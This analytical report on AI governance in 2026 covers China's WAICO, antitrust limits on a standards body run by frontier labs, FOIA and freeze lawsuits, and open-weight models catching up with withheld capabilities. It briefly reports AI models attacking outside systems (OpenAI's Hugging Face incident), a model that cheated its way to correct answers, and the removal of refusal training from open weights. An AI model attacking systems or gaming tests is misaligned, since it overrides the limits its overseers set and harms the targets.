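A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other international AI bodies, laws and declarations. They argued that China had designed an organisation to fill a position that no established global body held.

They first classified each of the fifteen by its admission test. "Values-gated" bodies admit states that share certain political values, "capability-gated" ones require technical capability, "regional" ones depend on location, and "universal-open" ones accept any state. Their results also use the label "club" for groups such as BRICS and the countries that attended the Bletchley summit. They then rated how much each founding text emphasises different principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five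 of the ratings:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that the text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety. A separate measure of breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership. These are ten of the fifteen cases:

| Instrument or institution | Admission test | Orientation | Breadth |
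|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal-open | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Universal-open | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Universal-open | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Universal-open | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
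| OECD AI Principles | Capability-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration and has no organisation, so WAICO would be the first standing body to do so.

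The position is empty only if its boundary lies between UNESCO's score of +1.0 and the Chinese initiative's +1.5. UNESCO also has universal membership and a positive score, but the paper treats it as close to the centre.

The formula also favours positive scores, because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. Scores can range from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO. Averaging each group of principles before subtracting would correct this. It might also help the paper's argument by moving UNESCO closer to zero.

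Some other choices are open to dispute too. The OECD principles count as capability-gated, although governments outside the OECD, including Brazil's and Egypt's, have adopted them. The fifteen do not include the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues expect that it would fall near the centre, but they did not score it. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent coders would reach the same ratings.

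The June rating of WAICO was based on Chinese statements of intent, since no treaty had yet been signed. WAICO scored one out of five for formal structure because it had no charter, secretariat, budget or voting rules. The July agreement provides for most of these. It also lists safe and ethical AI among the organisation's purposes, so a new rating might place WAICO's orientation somewhat closer to UNESCO's.

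Guey and colleagues made three predictions that WAICO's founding has begun to test. They expected no political condition for membership, and the agreement has none. They expected members to be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, which is broadly right. They also expected few members to belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and only a few are known to. But they say that a small overlap would reflect states' own choices, since WAICO is open to all. Their evidence shows that China offered something unusual, but not why other governments accepted it.

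### Whether the signatories had been left out

If exclusion led states to sign, the signatories should have taken part in earlier AI initiatives less often than other countries. For comparison, the UN Advisory Body counted 118 of 193 UN members (61%) that had joined none of seven initiatives.

Published accounts identify at least 18 of the first 29 signatories. China's foreign ministry named six, including China itself, and Caixin Global (2026) added Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) mentions Algeria, Serbia and South Africa, and Magliveras mentions Kenya. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister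 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight states that signed in late July. The table compares these 26 states with the participants in the seven initiatives.

| Signatories | In at least one earlier initiative | In none |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of the first 29 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Serbia, South Africa | Algeria, Belarus, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
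| Eight later signatories | Georgia | Brunei, Dominica, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

Of the 18 early signatories named in news reports, 11 (61%) had joined none of the initiatives, the same share as among UN members in general. The figure for all 29 early signatories is probably higher, because news reports tend to name the larger countries. If the remaining 11 had also joined none, it would be 76%. The later signatories were more clearly outsiders. The one exception was Georgia, which had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024.

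The most powerful signatories had already taken part in other international AI initiatives. China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Brazil joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and Serbia joined in 2022 and hosted the partnership's ministerial meeting in Belgrade in December 2024. Both countries were members when they signed up in Shanghai. Senegal has also belonged to the partnership since 2022, so the admission test does not rule out African states, though very few have joined.

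Russia can more plausibly say it was excluded. The Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, shortly before work on the AI convention began. The expulsion had nothing to do with AI, and opening an AI body to more states would not have removed the reason for it.

The case is weaker for the other absent states. Accounts of WAICO's founding don't mention any that had applied to the Global Partnership and been refused. Some may have thought an application would fail, or had too few officials to follow another set of meetings.

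### Chinese strategy, chips and promised aid

China had reasons to found WAICO regardless of its access to other bodies. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on building AI capacity. China could therefore already pursue many of its aims through the UN, but an organisation headquartered in Shanghai gives it more control over the agenda and more credit for the results. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out.

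WAICO could also strengthen China's position at the UN. Magliveras asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its discussions if WAICO produced binding rules. States that belong to both could agree on a position at WAICO in Shanghai and then argue for it at the UN in Geneva. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is more likely to play this role than to compete directly with the Western bodies. It would also make forum shopping easier, since Brazil or Serbia could take a proposal to WAICO if the Global Partnership turned it down.

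US restrictions on technology gave China another motive. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) presents these controls as the background to Xi's speech in Shanghai, in which he objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI. The controls exclude China from a market rather than a governance body, so a seat on the Global Partnership would not have lifted them.

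The restrictions also make foreign customers more valuable to Chinese companies. Huawei presented a new computing system for large data centres at the same conference, and WAICO, which is tasked with matching supply with demand, could help the company find buyers. The Business Times' *Waico* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That seems plausible if members adopt Chinese models, chips and technical standards together, because switching later would be expensive.

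For many of the other signatories, practical help may have mattered more than a vote. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, which ECNS says China will provide over five years. He also offered cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training offer is modest, at about 27 places a year for each of the other 37 signatories if only they shared them. But signing commits a government to little, so even a small benefit could be enough reason to sign.

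Iran's requests in Beijing fit this explanation, since Iran asked for computing power and models as well as an ethics department. A government that joined mainly for a say in the rules would care more about the Council's procedures and the drafting of standards. More members may take an interest in these once that work begins. Exclusion may have helped China recruit some of the smaller states, even if it was not why China founded the organisation.

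### The states that stayed out

None of the first 29 signatories belonged to the G7 or the EU. In October, China invited the European Commission to join, according to a report from Brussels relayed by Zerkalo.az. The following month, China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The EU and the United States are therefore abstainers. Both also belong to an alternative, Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI.

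European governments were much keener on the China-led development bank in 2015 than they are on WAICO. Membership offered them influence over large loans, and perhaps contracts for their companies. WAICO has no comparable funds, and the EU already has its own AI law.

India's absence is more surprising, because the country belongs to BRICS and often speaks for developing countries. Suspicion of China is probably part of the reason. The two countries compete for leadership of the developing world, and their soldiers fought a deadly clash on the disputed border in 2020. Yet India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and became its largest borrower, so it does not avoid every organisation that China leads.

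The bank gave India loans it wanted, whereas WAICO has less to offer it. India has a large supply of engineers. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and later chaired it, and in February 2026 it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi and joined Pax Silica. Joining WAICO would add little to India's influence and would support a competitor's project.

Brazil had similar access to earlier initiatives, including the Global Partnership, but signed. Access to Western-led bodies therefore cannot explain why the two countries chose differently. Their relations with China are a better explanation, since Brazil has no border dispute with China and exports far more to it than to any other country.

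## Competition complaints, lawsuits and public campaigns

A small laboratory or campaign group cannot found an organisation of states and is unlikely to have access to a president. It can still complain to a competition authority, sue, demand documents or try to turn the public against a governance body. Competition law is an obvious starting point for an excluded company in the United States, because it limits agreements between rivals and lets private parties sue for three times their losses.

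### When a shared standard breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards because standards can make products safer and help them work together.

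A company cannot win an antitrust case just by showing that a group excluded it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed.

Two older cases show how a group can have that kind of control. In 1945 the Court struck down rules that let members of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, obstruct the admission of their local competitors. The agency could still choose its members, but it could not reject an applicant for competing with an existing one. *Radiant Burners* (1961) arose after the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a new gas burner. The manufacturer alleged that competitors had influenced the tests and that gas utilities in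 the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court allowed the suit to proceed.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerns the capture of a standards body's vote. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many US states and cities adopt into law with little change. In 1980 its members were due to vote on approving plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit, and Allied Tube was the country's largest maker of steel conduit.

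Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal on plastic. Allied Tube signed up 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

A jury found that Allied Tube had subverted the process, although nobody had broken the association's rules. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Indian Head, reasoning that antitrust law tolerates private standards because fair procedures can stop members from using them to stifle competitors.

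Allied Tube had argued that packing the meeting was lobbying, since governments would adopt the result. US law gives lobbying broad protection. In *Noerr* (1961), the Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, even if hurting truckers was their aim. The Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The main exception is a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a rival.

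The Court refused to extend this protection to a vote inside a private association whose members compete in the market. But the jury's award covered only losses from the code's direct effect on buyers, not losses from governments adopting it. A company harmed by a private standard therefore has its best claim before the standard becomes law.

Congress has also reduced the penalties for cooperation that companies disclose. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, not three times as much. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, kept this protection by notifying the government of members that had joined or left by October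 2025, according to PRIA's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026).

A 2004 amendment extended the limit on damages to standards organisations, but only if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part and stand to gain from the standard.

The limit on damages makes a large difference to a small plaintiff. A hypothetical suit that costs $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of success is worth bringing only if the award would exceed $25 million. A company would need to have lost that much to justify suing for single damages, but only a little over $8 million if damages were tripled.

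### A standards body run by three laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google intend to run the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. If they kept all the votes, it would have difficulty qualifying for the 2004 protection. They could notify it as a research venture instead, which would probably cover joint testing but not an agreement about when members may release products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds that existing law offers only partial protection.

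The founders would be safer from competition lawsuits under the version that Demis Hassabis proposed, which included federal supervision. Courts have held that close supervision of securities markets can displace competition law. The executives who stalled that plan may therefore have left the three laboratories easier to sue.

The risk depends on what the Authority does:

| What the Authority might do | Likely legal position |
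|---|---|
| Share attack methods and software flaws | Low risk, if members leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Publish tests that anyone may ignore | Hard to attack without evidence that buyers rely on them |
| Write a test that a rival fails for no good safety reason | A plausible claim, if customers insist on a pass |
| Persuade cloud companies to refuse models that lack its approval | The strongest claim for an excluded developer |
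| Agree on a joint slowdown | Serious risk, but customers have a better claim than rivals |
| Ask Congress to make its tests compulsory | Lawful lobbying |

A company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can clear it, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*. A plaintiff would still have to show that the threshold harmed competition and served no sufficient safety purpose, which is difficult when specialists disagree about how to measure the danger.

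The newsletter also describes the laboratories' close ties to the largest cloud companies. Google runs its own cloud, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. If these companies declined to host models that lacked the Authority's approval, a small developer would be in much the same position as the maker of the gas burner. There is no sign that anyone plans this, but insurers or large customers could have a similar effect without intending to.

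A standard can also break competition law by holding members back. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, as Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports. A safety standard would avoid this problem if it set a minimum that members were free to exceed.

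An agreement among the leaders to slow development would help a rival outside it, which could catch up while they waited. US courts generally do not let a company sue over a restraint on its competitors that benefits it, so Cohere or Mistral would have trouble challenging a slowdown, even if they resented being left out. Customers who get worse products for their money have a more natural claim.

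Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. They accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement and want to represent other US subscribers (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

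They will have to prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made one. Lawyers also disagree about how a court should treat a real agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the law protects such agreements as limited restrictions that support a lawful purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had created a problem for themselves by proposing the slowdown itself, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures with later releases as a side effect.

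Even a strong case takes years: Indian Head lost the vote in 1980 and didn't win in the Supreme Court until 1988. If a ruling on an AI test took that long, the laboratory would probably have abandoned the model in question well before it came. The threat of a suit may be more useful to an excluded company than a verdict, because it gives the founders a reason to admit outsiders and write fair procedures from the start.

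### What the FTC and the Justice Department have done

Companies cannot easily tell what the two federal competition agencies would permit. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told an audience that his team monitored collaboration among AI companies (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

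The matter became public when Amodei wrote an essay asking the government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss certain safety questions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied on 15 September, giving his personal opinion and naming no company. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had already objected similarly to rules that a few companies write "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

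OpenAI did not ask for a waiver at that stage. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on the same day that the company saw no need for one and had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their models' capabilities.

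The Justice Department sounded more accommodating. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that officials might update a 2014 policy statement on sharing cyberattack information. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

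The 2014 statement offers reassurance to companies that exchange technical details, such as signs of an attack and defenses against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. This process could also help excluded companies, since the department could consider who may join and who writes the tests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

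The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers rather than competition concerns. About two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency was also expected to examine METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

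NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* says that Ferguson started the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The inquiry therefore predates the public argument about the three-company standards body, so complaints from excluded rivals do not explain it. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with the FTC's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which did concern competition. Neither agency has announced a competition case about safety standards. Ferguson's remarks suggest he would be sympathetic to complaints from companies like Cohere, but he was objecting to new regulation as well as to the exemption, so he may not help a company that wants strict rules and a part in writing them.

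### The secret review framework

Civil society groups complained that they could not read the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. When the administration finished the framework in August 2026, it planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to three people cited in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations.

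On 7 August Protect Democracy, a legal non-profit, requested records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request federal records. It asked for the scheme's text, list of participants, terms of participation and legal authority. It also asked for faster handling because Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections for a related programme, and because new models were already going through review. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court.

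Protect Democracy then sued. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, dated 1 September 2026, it asked a judge to order the agencies to speed up. Winning the motion would not guarantee publication, since the agencies could still withhold classified passages or rely on the act's other exemptions.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and may entrench the largest companies' models. It accepts that the government may need to withhold some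 portions.

That concession makes the request hard to refuse on security grounds. The exact test questions should stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide the rules for deciding which models need testing and what happens when one does badly. A small company could use that information to plan its next release, and an attacker would learn little from it.

The letter had no visible effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it does not appear to have been released since. The White House accord of late September was public, but it was a separate document.

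The 28 groups asked for information rather than seats, so the government could satisfy them almost entirely by publishing the framework. A week later, however, a coalition that included some of the same groups asked for much more. In a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it called for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. The coalition objected in principle to companies writing safety rules, so a few civil society seats on an industry body would not have satisfied it.

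### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed both letters, joined Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs want a judge to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

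Their claim rests on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, the law reaches well beyond harm to competitors and covers unlawful and unfair business practices in general. A plaintiff can use it to enforce duties found in other laws. The complaint argues roughly as follows:

1. California policy promotes the safe development of frontier AI, forbids businesses to create a public nuisance and protects computers from unauthorised access.
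2. The companies' models have already attacked other organisations' systems, and the companies admit that future models could do far more damage.
3. The companies are responsible for those models, because a California law stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted by itself.
4. Continued development is therefore an unfair practice that a court can stop.

Some of the complaint's best material comes from the companies' own statements. It quotes Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation and cites a filing, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

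The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, a requirement California voters added for private suits under this law in 2004. They say they had to divert resources from planned work to respond to the dangers of the companies' models (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The argument has a fair chance, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue on a similar basis, provided that its spending served an existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit.

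The remedy is a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline to act under this law when a case would require them to supervise a whole industry, and a freeze on five companies would come close to that. A judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable" and keep checking that the companies complied. A narrower order, such as one requiring particular safeguards during tests, would be easier to grant and enforce.

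The case has hardly begun, since defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Meta declined to comment on the day of filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond. In a separate case, Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the non-profits sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Fear of the court may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI also had its own reasons after the Hugging Face attack.

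Between Public Citizen's letter about transparency and its demand for a freeze, more reports of AI agents attacking outside systems came out, and Congress still did not pass a law. These are simpler explanations for the stronger demand than the idea that the group escalated because nobody would listen to it. Public Citizen also denies in its complaint that any industry has a right to regulate the development of such dangerous products itself, so it would probably have sued even if the companies had offered it a seat on their standards body.

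### Two treaties that small groups negotiated

Public Citizen has campaigned before against rules written by a small group, and that time its side won. In 1995 the members of the OECD, who numbered 29 by the end of the talks, began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. They planned to settle the text among themselves and then invite developing countries to join. The draft would have protected foreign investors against discrimination and let them take governments to international arbitration.

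Few people outside the negotiations paid attention until early 1997, when campaigners, including Public Citizen, obtained a draft and put it online. Groups in different countries could now criticise the same clauses. They feared that companies would demand compensation for environmental and labour laws, as Ethyl, a US company, was doing under similar rules in the North American trade agreement. It was suing Canada over restrictions on a fuel additive. Canada settled in 1998, paying about $13 million and lifting the restrictions.

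Around 600 organisations in some 70 countries joined the campaign. Parliamentary committees held hearings, and the European Parliament criticised the draft by a large majority in March 1998. The negotiators paused the talks that April. France's prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew France from the talks in October, and they ended in December.

The negotiating governments were divided, although campaigners credited themselves with the failure of the talks. France and Canada wanted to exempt culture, and European governments objected to a US law that punished foreign companies for doing business in Cuba. As members kept adding exceptions, business groups expected less from the agreement. The economist Edward Graham argued in *Fighting the Wrong Enemy* (2000) that the talks were already failing for such reasons. The campaign probably made it easier for France to leave and harder to revive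 the text, but more united governments might have withstood it.

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement is a better example of public opposition defeating a finished deal. The United States, Japan, the EU and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010 to strengthen enforcement against counterfeit goods and online piracy. They held the talks outside the World Trade Organization and the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries could have objected. China and India, which were not included, criticised the agreement at the WTO but could not stop it.

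The US government handled the draft much as the White House later handled its AI framework. In 2009 it refused a freedom of information request on national security grounds, but showed the internet chapter to about 40 people, mostly from companies and trade groups, who had to sign confidentiality agreements. A full draft leaked in March 2010, and the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand openness. The negotiators published an official draft in April and later dropped or softened some of the most disputed internet provisions.

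These changes came too late to win back public trust. Tens of thousands of people protested in Poland as it prepared to sign in January 2012, and demonstrations spread across Europe in February. Poland suspended ratification. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It could do so only because the Lisbon Treaty had given it a veto over most trade agreements in December 2009. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

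Secrecy does not fully explain this defeat either. In February 2011 the same parliament had approved a trade agreement with South Korea that contained detailed rules on enforcing intellectual property, and officials had negotiated that agreement behind closed doors too. The anti-counterfeiting agreement reached Poland just after Wikipedia and thousands of other sites had gone dark in protest against two US piracy bills, so many internet users were already alarmed. They cared about what the agreement might do to the internet, and probably not much about which countries had negotiated it. The secrecy still helped their campaign, because officials who had hidden the text for years struggled to persuade people that it was harmless.

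In both cases the protesters had influence through a government inside the talks or a parliament whose consent the treaty needed, either of which could refuse. Opponents of the current US arrangements have no equivalent, because the Standards Authority, the White House accord and the voluntary testing framework can all operate without a vote in Congress. Campaigners would have to persuade Congress to pass a law, which is much harder than persuading a parliament to reject a treaty. The World AI Cooperation Organization does need ratification, but by only three states, so no single parliament can stop it. A leak of the testing framework, however, would immediately give small developers most of what the 28 organisations had requested for them.

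## Developing AI outside the body's rules

An outsider can also ignore a governance body and keep building, which requires no lobbyists, lawyers or rival organisation. When members hold back a dangerous capability, this protects people only until a capable outsider releases something similar.

Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, Zhipu, a Chinese developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, launched GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested both models on attacking the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50.

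Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai at first held back the model's weights to finish safety work. By the beginning of October, anyone could download them. Judging by this one test, a comparable ability therefore became available without Anthropic's controls four to six months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided on the restriction itself, but a rule agreed by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would not have bound Z.ai either, since Z.ai is not a member.

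A developer loses most of its control when it publishes a model's weights. It can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. An attacker might not need to undo the training, because when the security company Irregular gave the official version 13 attack scenarios, it refused none and completed three at least once (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

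### How much time members can buy

Suppose members withhold a capability for *h* months, and the best open-weight developers trail them by *g* months. General availability here means that anyone can use the capability without controls that its developer can enforce. Withholding then delays general availability by the smaller of the two numbers:

delay = min(h, g)

The table uses lags of 3 months, roughly the current estimate for AI capability overall, and 6.5 months, the midpoint of a current estimate for cybersecurity.

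| Members withhold the capability for | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6.5 months |

If developers outside the body are three months behind its members, withholding a capability for a year gains no more time than withholding it for three months. During the other nine months, members lose sales and defenders lack a useful tool (a drawback that the Open Secure AI Alliance emphasises), while withholding the capability provides little protection.

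A further problem is that open-weight competitors catch up on some capabilities sooner than others, while a single model combines many capabilities. If members withhold a whole model because of its hacking ability, open-weight competitors can match it for ordinary work after about three months, but not for hacking until the sixth or seventh month. Between those dates, the restriction still protects people, but customers have a good reason to switch, so members will probably be most tempted to abandon the restriction then. They can reduce this temptation by selling a version with the dangerous functions blocked, though this works only if the blocks hold.

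Members can also change the lag. Some American companies suspect Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so members might slow them down by withholding their models. If members paused their research, the lag would shorten. A closed developer outside the body, such as SpaceXAI, might release a similar model before any open-weight laboratory did, although it could still monitor its users.

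Even a few months can be useful, and AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. With several months' warning, a software company could learn to deliver its fixes faster.

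Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already made the dispute about restricting Anthropic's model irrelevant. GLM-5.3 soon supported his view of the trend. But "moot" is too strong if defenders used the months in between well.

### What the estimates of the lag measure

The three-month figure comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method. He scores all models on one fixed version of a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly released closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between the two releases.

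By Raschka's measure, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights were released in early November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The gap at release is the better guide to *g*, since that is when the capability becomes available to everyone. But Raschka counts only publicly released closed models. If laboratories keep their best models private, his measure understates the relevant gap, which starts when members could have released the capability.

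In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity tests, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

Cyber ability does not always lag further behind, though. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from the previous December overall but one from February in cybersecurity. In AISI's tests of the same model, the lag varied with the kind of hacking. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

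| Tester | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General tests, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
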